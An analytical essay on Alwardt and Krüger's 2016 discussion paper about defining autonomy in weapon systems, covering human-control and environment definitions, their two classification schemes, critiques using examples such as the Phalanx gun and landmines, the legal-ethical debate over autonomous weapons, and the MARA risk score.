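# "Autonomy of Weapon Systems": Alwardt and Krüger's 2016 paper on defining autonomy in weapons

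## Why the paper was written and which definitions it examined

Christian Alwardt and Martin Krüger's *Autonomy of Weapon Systems* is an eight-page discussion paper about what "autonomy" should mean when applied to weapons. Alwardt is a physicist, and Krüger was then a lieutenant colonel in the German army. The Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH), where both worked, published the paper in February 2016. It contains no experiments or data. Alwardt and Krüger collect existing definitions, look for what these share, and then offer two ways to classify weapons, one using a two-dimensional grid and the other a three-dimensional space. They concede that neither clearly separates automatic from autonomous weapons.

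Alwardt and Krüger wrote for a debate among governments about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), roughly, weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The debate took place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty under which states prohibit or restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Since 2014 its members had been holding informal expert meetings on LAWS in Geneva, for discussion, not legislation. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2016), 87 states attended in May 2014 and 90 in April 2015. In November 2015 the member states agreed to meet again in April 2016, though they held "widely divergent views", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots*. The new mandate, which the UN disarmament office UNODA reproduces, allowed the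 experts to agree on recommendations by consensus. Alwardt and Krüger's paper came out two months before the April 2016 meeting.

The delegations disagreed almost at once about how to define autonomy. Boulanin and Grip describe the positions of May 2014 in *Humanitarian arms control*, a section of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. France and the United States thought it too early to define a technology that nobody yet used, while Austria and Germany wanted the meeting to produce a more substantive definition. France understood autonomous systems as those that need no human supervision. Sweden pointed out that automation and autonomy lie on a continuum, which makes it hard to set a threshold between them.

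Delegations found more common ground in a different phrase, "meaningful human control". Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, recalls that the British campaign group Article 36 coined it to name the human control over individual attacks that growing autonomy calls into question. The phrase became a major theme of the 2014 meeting, but no one settled what "meaningful" required. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that, left undefined, it could end up as "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase".

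Alwardt and Krüger return to definitions because, they argue, states cannot control something "without a common understanding of the subject as such". Wegmann's *Autonomie unbemannter Waffensysteme*, an IFSH working paper from June 2014, warns that as long as governments and scholars share no standard, anyone can pick a convenient definition, use it to redescribe a weapon and create a legal grey area.

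The definition may not have to come first. In April 2015, Article 36 urged states in *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* to work out what human control they wanted to keep, and expected a prohibition to follow from that. Negotiators who took this approach could leave "autonomy" fairly loosely defined, but they would still have to decide which machines fall short of the required control, and that would involve much of the same work. Alwardt and Krüger's case for defining autonomy is therefore sound, though calling a better understanding of it a "crucial pre-requisite" is a little strong.

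The paper begins with Immanuel Kant's concept of autonomy as an individual's capacity for self-determination, which is a large part of why others may hold that individual morally accountable. Alwardt and Krüger observe that very little of this applies to robots, since they are not individuals, they do not develop self-determination over time, and it is hard to imagine anyone soon holding one answerable for its actions. Military writers nevertheless use the word more and more. Article 36's *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2014) notes that engineers use it in a far more modest sense, to describe a system, such as a self-driving car, that can operate without direct human control.

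The difference between the two meanings affects what a ban would cover. Wegmann quotes a definition by the British Ministry of Defence under which an autonomous system understands "higher level intent and direction" and grasps a situation as well as a human does. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that no such machine exists or is in sight, and that a weapon is autonomous much earlier, once it chooses the target and fires on its own. A ban that used the British definition would therefore not apply to any weapon for a long time.

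### Definitions by human control

Most of the definitions in the survey are based on how much humans still do. The best known comes from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which sorts robotic weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of selecting and attacking targets. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input or interaction.

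Human Rights Watch counts a weapon in the middle category, with a human on the loop, as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the UN Human Rights Council, explains that supervision can become this limited because a robot may decide in nanoseconds, using information that the supervisor cannot practically access.

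Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, divided the same ground into five levels. Sharkey and Brehm, in *Losing control of our humanity*, use them too, and Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, derives a later version from research on how people supervise machines. Set beside the loops, the levels look like this:

| Level | Who does what | Corresponding loop |
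|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | In |
| 2 | The program suggests targets and a person chooses | In |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve | In |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | On |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Out |

Sharkey's scale distinguishes between kinds of human control that the loop categories group together. A soldier who picks the target and a soldier who presses "approve" on a computer's choice are both "in the loop," but most people would want to tell them apart.

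Alwardt and Krüger also quote a definition from *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015) by Scharre and Horowitz, two analysts writing for an American think tank. It defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. The quotation is a little unfair to its source. Alwardt and Krüger insert "[supervision]" after "input", but a machine can run without input while a person supervises it, and Scharre and Horowitz distinguish the two. Scharre and Horowitz also offer the sentence only as autonomy "in its simplest form".

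Scharre and Horowitz describe autonomy along three independent dimensions: the relation between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of decision that people hand over to it. They illustrate the third with a landmine and a toaster. Both are very simple machines that work with no human in the loop once someone has switched them on, but nobody would regard their risks as equal. They consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task.

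### Definitions by environment

A definition based on human control does not cover the environment in which a machine operates, and for this Alwardt and Krüger turn to Heyns. Automatic systems, such as household appliances, operate in a structured and predictable environment, while autonomous systems can function in an open one, where circumstances are unstructured and change. A washing machine and a robot crossing a crowded street may both run without anyone operating them, but only the robot has to deal with unexpected events.

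Alwardt and Krüger quote the roboticist George Bekey, who in a 2008 report on military robots defines autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world "without any form of external control" for extended periods once someone has activated the machine. His definition is broader than Heyns's, although Alwardt and Krüger treat the two as very close. It includes the absence of control and the duration of operation as well as the environment. "Real world" is also a weaker condition than "unpredictable", since the real world includes predictable places such as factory floors.

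From these definitions, Alwardt and Krüger derive two dimensions that they regard as independent: the degree of human control over information and decision processes, and the complexity of the environment. Human control can be high in a complex environment, as when an operator steers a machine by hand through a chaotic street, or low in a simple one, as when a machine runs unattended in a sealed hall.

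Alwardt and Krüger then break the process into four classes of function, which they take from a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who study how people work with automated systems. A machine can acquire information, analyse it, select a decision or action, and carry out that action. Alwardt and Krüger use "partial autonomy" to mean that a machine takes over some of these functions and leaves the rest to people.

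South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, which Human Rights Watch describes, shows how such a split works. It detects people in the demilitarised zone with heat and motion sensors and alerts a command centre, so it acquires the information and does at least part of the analysis. Soldiers then speak to the person and decide whether to fire the robot's machine gun. The robot also has an automatic mode in which it can make that decision itself, which moves the third function from people to the machine with no change to the hardware.

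### Close-in guns and the limits of human control

Alwardt and Krüger consider human control alone insufficient to define autonomy because it cannot distinguish autonomous systems from automatic ones. Human control is measured by what people do, so if nobody intervenes, a machine that follows a fixed programme rates the same as one that copes with situations its programmers did not foresee.

The Phalanx, a close-in gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft, illustrates the difficulty. The US Navy first installed it in 1980. It searches for a threat, tracks it, fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute and assesses whether it has destroyed the target. An operator may be able to stop it, but has hardly any time to do so. The military analyst Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes on the land-based version, put the time for a veto at half a second and added that few operators would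 want to challenge the machine anyway.

Judged by human control alone, the Phalanx ranks at or near the top of the autonomy scale, next to an imaginary robot that walks through a city deciding whom to shoot. Human Rights Watch instead calls such guns automatic, relying on Sharkey's distinction between a robot arm that paints cars in a structured setting and a robot that adjusts its movements to an open setting. Wegmann also calls them automatic, but is more explicit about the awkwardness. He writes that close-in guns really belong out of the loop *de facto*, but he classes them as automatic because they react as programmed and cannot make their own decisions, and because they work in relatively structured surroundings of low complexity.

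Of these grounds, the surroundings depend on where people use the gun, while the ability to decide belongs to the machine. That ability is hard to use as a test, because on Sharkey's account an autonomous robot also runs a program and merely uses its sensors to adjust what it does, and the Phalanx uses sensors too. The classification therefore rests mostly on the environment, which can change while the gun stays the same. The US Army deployed the land version at bases in Iraq in 2005, and Human Rights Watch points out that over a populated area even a successful interception can shower civilians with shrapnel. Alwardt and Krüger do not claim to know how populated or unpredictable a place must be before "automatic" stops being the right word, and write that "one will not be able to draw a sharp line anyway."

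### One weapon on four scales

Wegmann had also tried to place real weapons on existing scales. Besides the three loops, he used a scale from a 2002 US Army Science Board study, which runs from remote control at 0 to groups of cooperating autonomous machines at 10. The Sheridan scale, from the same 2000 paper as the four functions, runs from a computer that gives no help at 1 to one that decides everything and ignores the human at 10. The levels of NASA's eight-level spaceflight scale are based on whether the human or the computer ranks the options and how much of the result the human gets to see.

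The disagreement is clear from where he places two weapons, MANTIS and Taranis. MANTIS is a German close-in gun for protecting military camps, of the same general type as the Phalanx. Taranis was a British combat drone, then in development, that could search for and identify an enemy but needed a human command to attack.

| Scale | MANTIS gun | Taranis drone |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch loops | On the loop, in practice out | In the loop |
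| Army Science Board, 0 to 10 | Possibly 4 | Possibly 4 |
| Sheridan, 1 to 10 | 6 | 4 or 5 |
| NASA, 1 to 8 | Perhaps 6 or higher | 3 to 5 |

The two weapons rank equally on the Army's scale because both make simple decisions. The gun distinguishes between incoming objects, and the drone distinguishes friend from foe. On Sheridan's scale the gun ranks higher, because it fires unless somebody vetoes the shot, whereas the drone proposes a target and waits for approval. People can therefore agree on every fact about the two machines and still disagree about which is more autonomous. The Korean sentry robot's ranking varies even within Sheridan's scale. Wegmann puts it at level 5 when a human must approve the shot, and probably at level 7 because of its automatic mode.

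The individual numbers are only partly reliable, because Wegmann often worked from manufacturers' descriptions that he could not check, and he reduced the richer models to machine decision-making so that he could compare them. His main finding does not depend on every number being right. The rankings vary because the scales measure different things, and better data on MANTIS would not change that. He preferred the Army's scale, which was designed for military systems and separates automatic from autonomous operation. He found no weapon, in service or in development, that was fully autonomous on any of the four scales.

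Wegmann also shows that discussions in Geneva had already paired control with environment before 2016. By his account, the draft report of the May 2014 meeting made the degree of autonomy depend on both. The final report, as Boulanin and Grip quote it, attributes the idea to some of the experts, who also included the system's function and the complexity of its tasks. Alwardt and Krüger do not cite Wegmann, although he had written for the same institute twenty months earlier and had quoted the same passages from Bekey and Heyns. They went on to mark steps along each of the two dimensions, so that a weapon could be placed on both at once.

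## The two classification schemes, step by step

### The two-dimensional grid

Alwardt and Krüger built their first scheme from the two dimensions they found in existing definitions. They divide human control over information and decision processes into four levels (total, partial, supervised and none) and the environment into two (predictable and unpredictable). They kept both scales simple so that the scheme would also suit machines that are not weapons.

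Four steps crossed with two give eight boxes but only seven levels, because total control counts as "human-operated" in either environment.

| Level | Human control | Environment | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-operated | Total | Either | Performs all the processes, but only with human input |
| Partially automatic | Partial | Predictable | Performs some of the processes without human input |
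| Human-supervised automatic | Supervised | Predictable | Performs some or all of the processes under human oversight |
| Automatic | None | Predictable | Performs all the processes without human input |
| Partially autonomous | Partial | Unpredictable | Performs some of the processes without human input |
| Human-supervised autonomous | Supervised | Unpredictable | Performs some or all of the processes under human oversight |
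| Autonomous | None | Unpredictable | Performs all the processes without human input |

Whether a level is "automatic" or "autonomous" depends only on the environment. A Phalanx gun supervised by an operator is therefore "human-supervised automatic" on an empty sea and "human-supervised autonomous" above a busy town. A treaty based on these levels would have to regulate where armies use weapons as well as which weapons they own.

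The seven levels do not form a single ranking from least to most autonomous. An automatic machine has less human control than a partially autonomous one, but the partially autonomous machine works in a harder environment, and the grid provides no way to decide which is more autonomous overall. The definitions of "partially" and "human-supervised" also overlap. A drone that finds and tracks vehicles by itself while an operator watches and decides whether to fire meets both definitions, because it performs some of the processes without human input and does so under oversight.

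Many of the surveyed definitions group weapons under human supervision with weapons under no human control. Human Rights Watch does this when the supervision is very limited. The assumption is that people can oversee such machines only poorly in practice. Alwardt and Krüger acknowledge this assumption and do not dispute it, but they separate the two categories because the governments in Geneva were discussing supervision, under terms such as "meaningful human control". They also hoped the distinction would help with ethical and legal questions.

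There are practical reasons to agree with them. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the operator of a defensive gun may be too slow to prevent a wrong attack, but point out that the operator can still stop the gun from making another. Operators are also on the same ship or base as the gun, so they can disable the hardware by hand if the software fails or someone hacks it. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, human operators who can intervene supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time. Without a separate step for supervision, the grid would group most of the autonomous weapons now in use with machines that nobody can stop. The step is still very broad, since an operator with a minute to react and one with half a second both count as supervisors.

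Alwardt and Krüger do not give ethics and law a separate dimension because they assume that these questions are already part of the information and decision processes. Deciding to attack someone includes deciding whether the attack is lawful, so the control scale already shows who makes both decisions.

The ICRC's view of legal responsibility gives a reason to doubt the grid. It holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that duty to a machine. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to make that judgment before switching the weapon on, for every strike it might carry out, over the whole area and period of its operation. The judgment therefore comes before the processes the grid describes, so the grid doesn't show how much human judgment preceded the use of a weapon with no human control. The grid also doesn't record what a weapon attacks. Scharre and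 Horowitz note that weapons aimed at people pose a different risk to civilians from weapons aimed at objects, yet an anti-missile gun and an anti-personnel gun could share a level.

### A landmine on the grid

Alwardt and Krüger do not apply the grid to any actual weapon. Even a landmine, one of the crudest weapons, poses a problem for it.

Once a soldier has laid an anti-personnel mine under a path that villagers use, nobody controls it. Its environment is unpredictable, because the next person on the path could be an enemy soldier, a farmer or a child. On a literal reading, the mine is therefore "autonomous", the highest level, along with the imaginary armed robot in the city. Scharre and Horowitz, by contrast, use mines as an example of "automatic" devices, because they respond to their surroundings in a very simple, mechanical way. The second dimension should have kept such a simple machine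 out of the autonomous level.

Part of the trouble is the wording. Heyns describes autonomous systems as those that "can function" in an open environment, which is an ability. Alwardt and Krüger's definition of the autonomous level requires only that a machine be located in an unpredictable environment while it performs its processes. The mine on the path is in such an environment but has no means of coping with it.

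A defender of the grid could also reply that the definitions do not apply to a pressure switch because it performs no information or decision process. This reply would rest on an argument in Sauer's *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024). Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University Munich who has also written with Alwardt, observes that a tripwire mine is either off or on and does not select targets, so it has no autonomy in selecting and attacking them. He contrasts it with anti-tank mines that use sensors, such as the German PARM, a design based on 1980s technology. The PARM stands beside a road and measures how much light passes through a thin fibre-optic cable laid across the road. A car can drive over the cable safely, but a tank squeezes it enough to fire the warhead. Sauer calls this autonomy, "albeit crude".

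The ICRC, by contrast, includes weight among the things that an autonomous weapon's sensor may measure, and it describes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The PARM example also makes Sauer's distinction look less clear, because the cable responds to pressure just as a simple switch does and only sorts what passes over it more finely. The reply is reasonable for the simplest mines, but anyone who accepts it has to judge how much processing a machine must do before the processing counts, and neither dimension of the grid measures that.

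The engineers Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) dealt with the same difficulty in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, published by the US standards institute NIST. They remark that a washing machine is not highly autonomous just because it needs no one during a wash. They therefore rate unmanned systems on three axes: independence from humans, complexity of the environment and complexity of the mission. Alwardt and Krüger do not cite this work, but their second scheme also has three axes, and the first two are much the same.

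### The three-dimensional space

Alwardt and Krüger call the new dimension "system intelligence" (their quotation marks). It covers how well a machine senses its surroundings and processes the information, and therefore how well it assesses a situation. They stress that an intelligent machine is not necessarily autonomous, since people may keep control of it. But a machine that works alone in a difficult place may need some intelligence.

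They score each dimension in numbered steps. On the control scale a higher number means less control.

| Step | System intelligence | Intended human control | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very simple, such as a sensor with two states | Total, by remote control or by actions coded in advance | Static operation on a battlefield, within a fixed perimeter |
| 2 | Assesses simple static situations | Partial, for example over finding targets or firing | Mobile operation on a battlefield |
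| 3 | Assesses more complex static situations | Supervision, with the ability to override or abort | Contested environment |
| 4 | Assesses simple dynamic situations | None over the time and nature of actions | Civil environment |
| 5 | Assesses more complex dynamic situations | | |
| 6 | Assesses a broad range of complex dynamic situations, through its programming | | |
| 7 | Assesses all complex dynamic situations as a human operator would, through self-learning | | |

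The space has 112 possible positions, compared with seven levels in the grid. Alwardt and Krüger placed four weapons in the space. They estimated the values from assumed characteristics and missions and offered them only as examples.

| Weapon | Environment | Human control | System intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | 2 to 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Anti-personnel mine | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Phalanx | 1 | 3 | 4 |
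| Cruise missile | 2 to 4 | 1 | 3 |

The Reaper is an American armed drone that a crew flies remotely. It and the cruise missile each have a range of values for the environment because armed forces can send them over a battlefield, into defended airspace or over a town. Alwardt and Krüger do not justify each score, but some are easy to explain. Cruise missiles often navigate by measuring the ground below with a radar altimeter and comparing it with a stored map, as Scharre and Horowitz describe. Terrain is complex but does not move, which fits step 3 for intelligence. The Phalanx has to follow fast-moving objects, which fits step 4.

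"Autonomy of Weapon Systems" scores "intended" control. The Phalanx gets a 3 for supervision because its designers gave the operator a way to intervene, however little time the operator really has. *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems* (Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues, 2015), which Alwardt had co-written two months earlier, presents a risk-scoring scheme that rates "actual" control instead. It credits the Phalanx operator only with the power to abort the whole mission.

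Ranked from most to least human control, the four weapons are the cruise missile, the Reaper, the Phalanx and the mine. The mine also ranks last on intelligence, although people often expect the autonomous weapon with the least human control to be the most intelligent. Four hand-picked weapons prove little, but they illustrate why Alwardt and Krüger treat control and intelligence as separate dimensions.

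This also removes the difficulty with the village path. Alwardt and Krüger place their mine on a battlefield, at step 1 for the environment. If we move it to the path and score the place as civil, its coordinates become 4 for the environment, 4 for control and 1 for intelligence. The imaginary robot in the city would also score 4 for the environment and 4 for control, but perhaps 6 or 7 for intelligence. The two machines share a box in the grid, but in the space they are at nearly opposite ends of the intelligence scale.

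The extra dimension also distinguishes between kinds of mine. Sauer imagines a future PARM that would fire only if an object resembled a particular Russian tank in appearance, sound, weight and heat. Soldiers could switch it off remotely. It would rank higher than a pressure mine on the intelligence scale, and if somebody monitored the link, its control score would be 3 instead of 4. Only the difference in control would show on the grid.

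In the three-dimensional scheme, however, Alwardt and Krüger no longer name positions or mark where "automatic" ends and "autonomous" begins. This is partly why the village mine is no longer misnamed. The lack of names may not matter much to a regulator, since three separate facts about a weapon are more useful than one disputed label. But the scheme cannot replace the definition that the negotiators lacked.

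### Problems with the scales

Alwardt and Krüger call their scales a "first attempt" that others should discuss and improve. They do not examine specific weaknesses, but their four examples show several.

The cruise missile and the mine are at opposite ends of the control scale, with scores of 1 and 4, although people fix the behaviour of both in advance. The missile gets a 1 because the scale counts "hard-coded actions in advance" as total human control. By that rule the mine should get a 1 too, since its maker determined exactly what it would do when somebody stepped on it. The rule also conflicts with the first half of the paper, where Alwardt and Krüger say that machines following pre-programmed instructions are automatic, because "automatic" means no human control in the grid.

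The two weapons do differ in how the target is chosen. Scharre and Horowitz explain that whoever launches a guided weapon has decided which target or group of targets it should hit. Whoever lays a mine knows where it is, but not who will set it off. The ICRC similarly counts mines as autonomous weapons but excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that somebody has already defined. Alwardt and Krüger could have justified their scores by making the choice of target the test for the first step, but the scale as they worded it does not support those scores.

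The comparison with the Reaper is odder still, because the drone gets a 2, for partial control, and the cruise missile a 1, for total control. The scale also counts remote control as total control, and Scharre and Horowitz write that people pilot today's drones remotely and control any use of weapons at all times. A cruise missile can fly for several hours, and they note that the people who launched it may have no detailed, up-to-date view of the target just before impact, and that nobody can redirect some guided weapons after launch. The Block IV version of the American Tomahawk has a communications link for redirecting it, but a missile could score 1 with or without such a link, since its route is coded in advance. It is hard to see why a missile that nobody can redirect should count as more firmly under human control than a drone with a crew watching through its cameras.

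The environment scale has a different fault. It measured predictability in the grid, but in the space, steps 1 and 2 differ in whether the weapon moves, step 3 introduces the enemy, and step 4 introduces civilians. These conditions can occur together. A sentry gun in a besieged town is static, in contested territory and among civilians, so one could rate it 1, 3 or 4, and Alwardt and Krüger give no rule for choosing. The steps are also not in order of predictability, because a battlefield where both sides are trying to deceive each other may be much harder to predict than a quiet residential street.

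All of these factors are relevant to risk, and putting civilians at the top makes sense for finding where mistakes would do the most harm. But the four steps then no longer show how difficult the environment is for the machine. Huang and colleagues list what can make an environment complex, including terrain, weather, light, radio interference, and the number and kinds of objects in it. The four steps include hardly any of these.

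The change also makes it harder to use the scales together. Huang and colleagues suggest that the risk of a mission grows with the gap between what the mission requires and what the machine can do. Estimating that gap requires describing the environment and the machine in the same terms. The intelligence scale runs from simple static to complex dynamic situations, and an environment scale with the same steps would have shown whether a machine could handle its environment. With the existing scales, nobody can tell whether intelligence 4 is enough for a contested environment, because "contested" does not indicate how complex or fast-changing the situation is.

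Step 7, the top of the intelligence scale, combines the ability to assess every situation as a human would with learning as the way to achieve it, although a machine can learn and still be poor at its task. The ICRC is particularly worried about weapons whose behaviour can change through learning after someone has activated them, because the user can no longer foresee what they will attack. A weapon that scores higher for intelligence is therefore not necessarily more predictable.

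Finally, the numbers are only rankings. Step 3 on the control scale means less control than step 2, but nobody has established how much less, or whether the gap is as large as the one between steps 3 and 4. Huang and colleagues caution that the differences between successive levels of autonomy may vary and be partly subjective. Alwardt and Krüger use the term "vector space" and draw the weapons as points in a three-dimensional picture, which can lead readers to see some weapons as close together and others as far apart, although the paper does not calculate distances.

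A short calculation shows why readers should resist this. A Reaper over a battlefield has the coordinates 2, 2 and 4, the Phalanx has 1, 3 and 4, and the mine has 1, 4 and 1. The straight-line distance from the Phalanx to the Reaper is √2, or about 1.4, and from the Phalanx to the mine √10, or about 3.2, so the Phalanx appears much more like the drone than the mine. But the control steps, which give the second coordinate, could instead be numbered 1, 2, 6 and 7, perhaps because giving up the decision to fire seems a much bigger change than the others. The steps stay in the same order, but the distance from the Phalanx to the Reaper becomes √17, or about 4.1, while the distance to the mine is still 3.2. The Phalanx now appears more like the mine. Both numberings are consistent with everything Alwardt and Krüger wrote about the steps.

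The different lengths of the scales have a similar effect. Two weapons can differ by up to six steps in intelligence but only three in control or environment, so intelligence can affect the distance between them more, although nobody argued that it should.

Weapons can still be compared on each scale separately. Without weighting the scales, one weapon ranks above another only if it is at least as high on all three and higher on at least one. Only one of the six pairs among the four examples meets this condition. By the paper's scores, the Reaper ranks above the cruise missile because it has less human control and more intelligence in the same environment. Even that result would disappear if one rated the missile as having less human control than the Reaper. In every other pair, one weapon is higher on one scale and lower on another. Alwardt and Krüger hoped that the space would distinguish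 weapons by their "overall level of automation/ autonomy", but to rank the other five pairs, someone would first have to decide how much each scale should count.

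## Where autonomy becomes a problem

The three-dimensional space is useful even if we don't use it to rank weapons. Alwardt and Krüger suggest that it may contain regions, which we can call problem zones, where using a weapon conflicts with norms and laws. Their only example is a "dump" system (presumably a misprint for "dumb") that acts on its own in a complex civil environment.

The problem in this example comes from a combination of factors. A robot with crude sensors can work among civilians if a careful operator steers it, and an unsupervised weapon does less harm where there are no people. The problem zone therefore differs from a limit on autonomy, which would treat all weapons above a certain level alike. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, also argue that being autonomous does not make a system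 problematic. Few people object to a robot that plans its own path, but many object to one that uses facial recognition to find human targets. They add that anti-personnel mines raise ethical problems without any AI.

### Moving the mine

An anti-personnel mine on a fenced battlefield scores 1 for environment, 4 for control and 1 for intelligence. On a village path, its environment score rises to 4 and the other scores stay the same. The mine is then in the problem zone because it matches the example of a dumb system among civilians.

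Nobody can therefore tell whether a weapon is in the zone by inspecting only the weapon. Alwardt and Krüger accept this and propose that states might evaluate compliance with humanitarian and international law for each area of intended use. The Reaper drone and the cruise missile, whose environment scores run from 2 to 4, would then need separate judgments for a battlefield, contested territory and a town.

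The law on mines includes both this approach and an outright ban. The 1996 version of the CCW's protocol on mines permits long-lasting anti-personnel mines only inside a marked and monitored area, with fencing or other means to keep civilians out. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits its members from using anti-personnel mines at all.

The three coordinates do not capture one good argument for the stricter rule. A mine can stay active for more than ten years. If the armies leave, the fence rots and farmers return, the environment value changes from 1 to 4 although nobody has touched the mine. Anyone judging the mine by its intended use would still be rating it for the fenced battlefield.

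### A zone without a boundary

Alwardt and Krüger draw the problem zone as a solid shape inside the space and label it hypothetical. They do not give coordinates for its edges or a legal test for what belongs inside it. Their example classifies little more than one corner of the 112 positions. Readers cannot tell from the paper whether the zone also includes a mine with a slightly better sensor (4, 4, 2), a mine in contested territory (3, 4, 1) or a crude weapon with a supervisor (4, 3, 1).

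Exact boundaries would not be enough to decide whether a weapon is legal either. The law of war requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. A machine with a rifle and one with a large bomb could share all three coordinates but would be expected to cause very different amounts of harm.

If the zone begins only where human control ends, it might also miss some troubling systems that a person formally controls. Conn and colleagues note that software that only advises commanders may not count as an autonomous weapon, yet its use may greatly increase civilian deaths. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, describe people approving up to 80 computer-suggested targets an hour. Since a person must approve each target, such a system would probably score 2 for intended control, well below the mine's 4. But at 80 targets an hour, that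 person has an average of 45 seconds for each decision.

### Capable machines without human control

A harder case is a weapon at the other end of the intelligence scale. Rated 4, 4 and 7, it would work among civilians with no human control but assess every situation as well as a human operator. Alwardt and Krüger do not say whether its use would be acceptable. They write that autonomy may require a certain degree of intelligence, depending on where the weapon is used and for what purpose, but this does not imply that enough intelligence makes autonomy acceptable.

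Schwarz and Renic, who study the ethics of war, would reject such a weapon however well it performed. They argue that killing has a moral meaning only humans can understand, and that a machine without that understanding must not have the power to decide whom to kill. Even soldiers who fire into an area without knowing exactly who is there, they argue, understand what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it. A machine might recognise all the relevant features of a target without understanding what it means to kill a person.

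The opposing view is that autonomous weapons should be judged by how well they comply with the law. Heller (2023), a professor of international law, argued that bias, negative emotions and physical limits badly distort soldiers' decisions, and that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers can. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied to Schwarz and Renic that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it can show that the weapon is able to comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. Heller thinks weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. Rejecting a weapon that met it would mean accepting more civilian deaths so that a human could do the killing.

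Heller is optimistic partly because, in Heller's view, the law's main rules usually depend on things a soldier can see, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag. Much of the work of applying them is therefore recognising objects. Heller allows for exceptions that need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns. Schwarz and Renic find this conception of the law too narrow. They also dispute Heller's forecast, because real systems learn from incomplete or unsuitable data and their makers prize speed and volume. Heller answers that soldiers also train on a limited range of situations, and that no exercise can expose them to a realistic fear of death.

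Better evidence could settle the dispute over performance, and Heller promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines cannot do better than soldiers. But that evidence is hard to get. Heller concedes that nobody can fully reproduce combat in an experiment, and the legal scholar Marta Bo, another critic in the exchange, doubts that machines can be compared with soldiers without statistics on human targeting errors. No test result would settle the moral dispute, because Schwarz and Renic's claim is about the meaning of killing.

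If Schwarz and Renic are right, autonomy is a problem at every level of the intelligence scale wherever a machine alone decides which people to kill. If Heller is right, the level of intelligence needed depends on the place. Modest intelligence may be enough on the open sea, while even step 7 may be too little in a city, since assessing a situation correctly does not guarantee hitting the right person. Alwardt and Krüger's proposal to judge each area of use fits Heller's approach better, but it does not commit them to his conclusion. Governments also remain divided over regulation. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a watered-down agreement in November left open whether future measures would be legally binding.

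### MARA's single score

Unlike the problem zone, MARA has a numerical threshold. Alwardt had already written this risk-scoring scheme with Marcel Dickow, Anja Dahlmann, Frank Sauer and Niklas Schörnig. They use fourteen factors, although they give the number as fifteen in their summary, and rate each on a scale up to 10.

| Group | Factors | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Range, endurance, speed | Travelling farther or faster, or operating longer without maintenance |
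| Armament | Weapon range, kill radius, number of uses before rearming | Greater destructive capacity |
| Human relevance | Actual human control | Less control |
| Information processing | Sensor coverage, kinds of sensor, interaction with the environment, abstraction of mission goals | A more capable machine |
| Exposition | Range, directionality and encryption of communication links | Greater vulnerability to hacking |

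"Interaction with the environment" covers only navigation. A machine that can only turn on the spot scores 1, one that avoids obstacles scores 4, and one that can follow traffic rules scores 6. "Abstraction of mission goals" measures how general an order the machine can carry out. A weapon that attacks indiscriminately scores 1, one that needs a person to mark the target with a laser scores 2, and one that picks targets for their strategic importance scores 10.

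The formula adds all fourteen scores and then counts the three most closely related to autonomy again:

MARA = sum of all factors + n × (human control + interaction with the environment + abstraction of mission goals)

Dickow and colleagues recommend a weighting factor n of 1, so that these three factors count double. The maximum is then 140 + 30 = 170 points.

The Reaper scores 17, 13, 2, 14 and 19 points in the five groups, for a basic sum of 65. Its three autonomy factors of 2, 3 and 2 add 7 points, bringing the total to 72 out of 170, or 42.4%. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it detects a radar and then crashes into it, also has a basic sum of 65, but its autonomy factors of 9, 3 and 3 bring its total to 80. The autonomy factors account for the entire 8-point difference between the Reaper, which has a crew, and the Harpy, which finds its own target.

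| System | Points | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| UCLASS, an extrapolated carrier drone | 107 | 62.9% |
| Swarm of hypothetical robot insects | 101 | 59.4% |
| Single robot insect | 90 | 52.9% |
| Eurofighter, a piloted combat aircraft | 83 | 48.8% |
| Swarm of armed boats using the CARACaS control system | 81 | 47.6% |
| Harpy | 80 | 47.1% |
| Reaper | 72 | 42.4% |
| Guardium, an Israeli unmanned ground vehicle | 70 | 41.2% |
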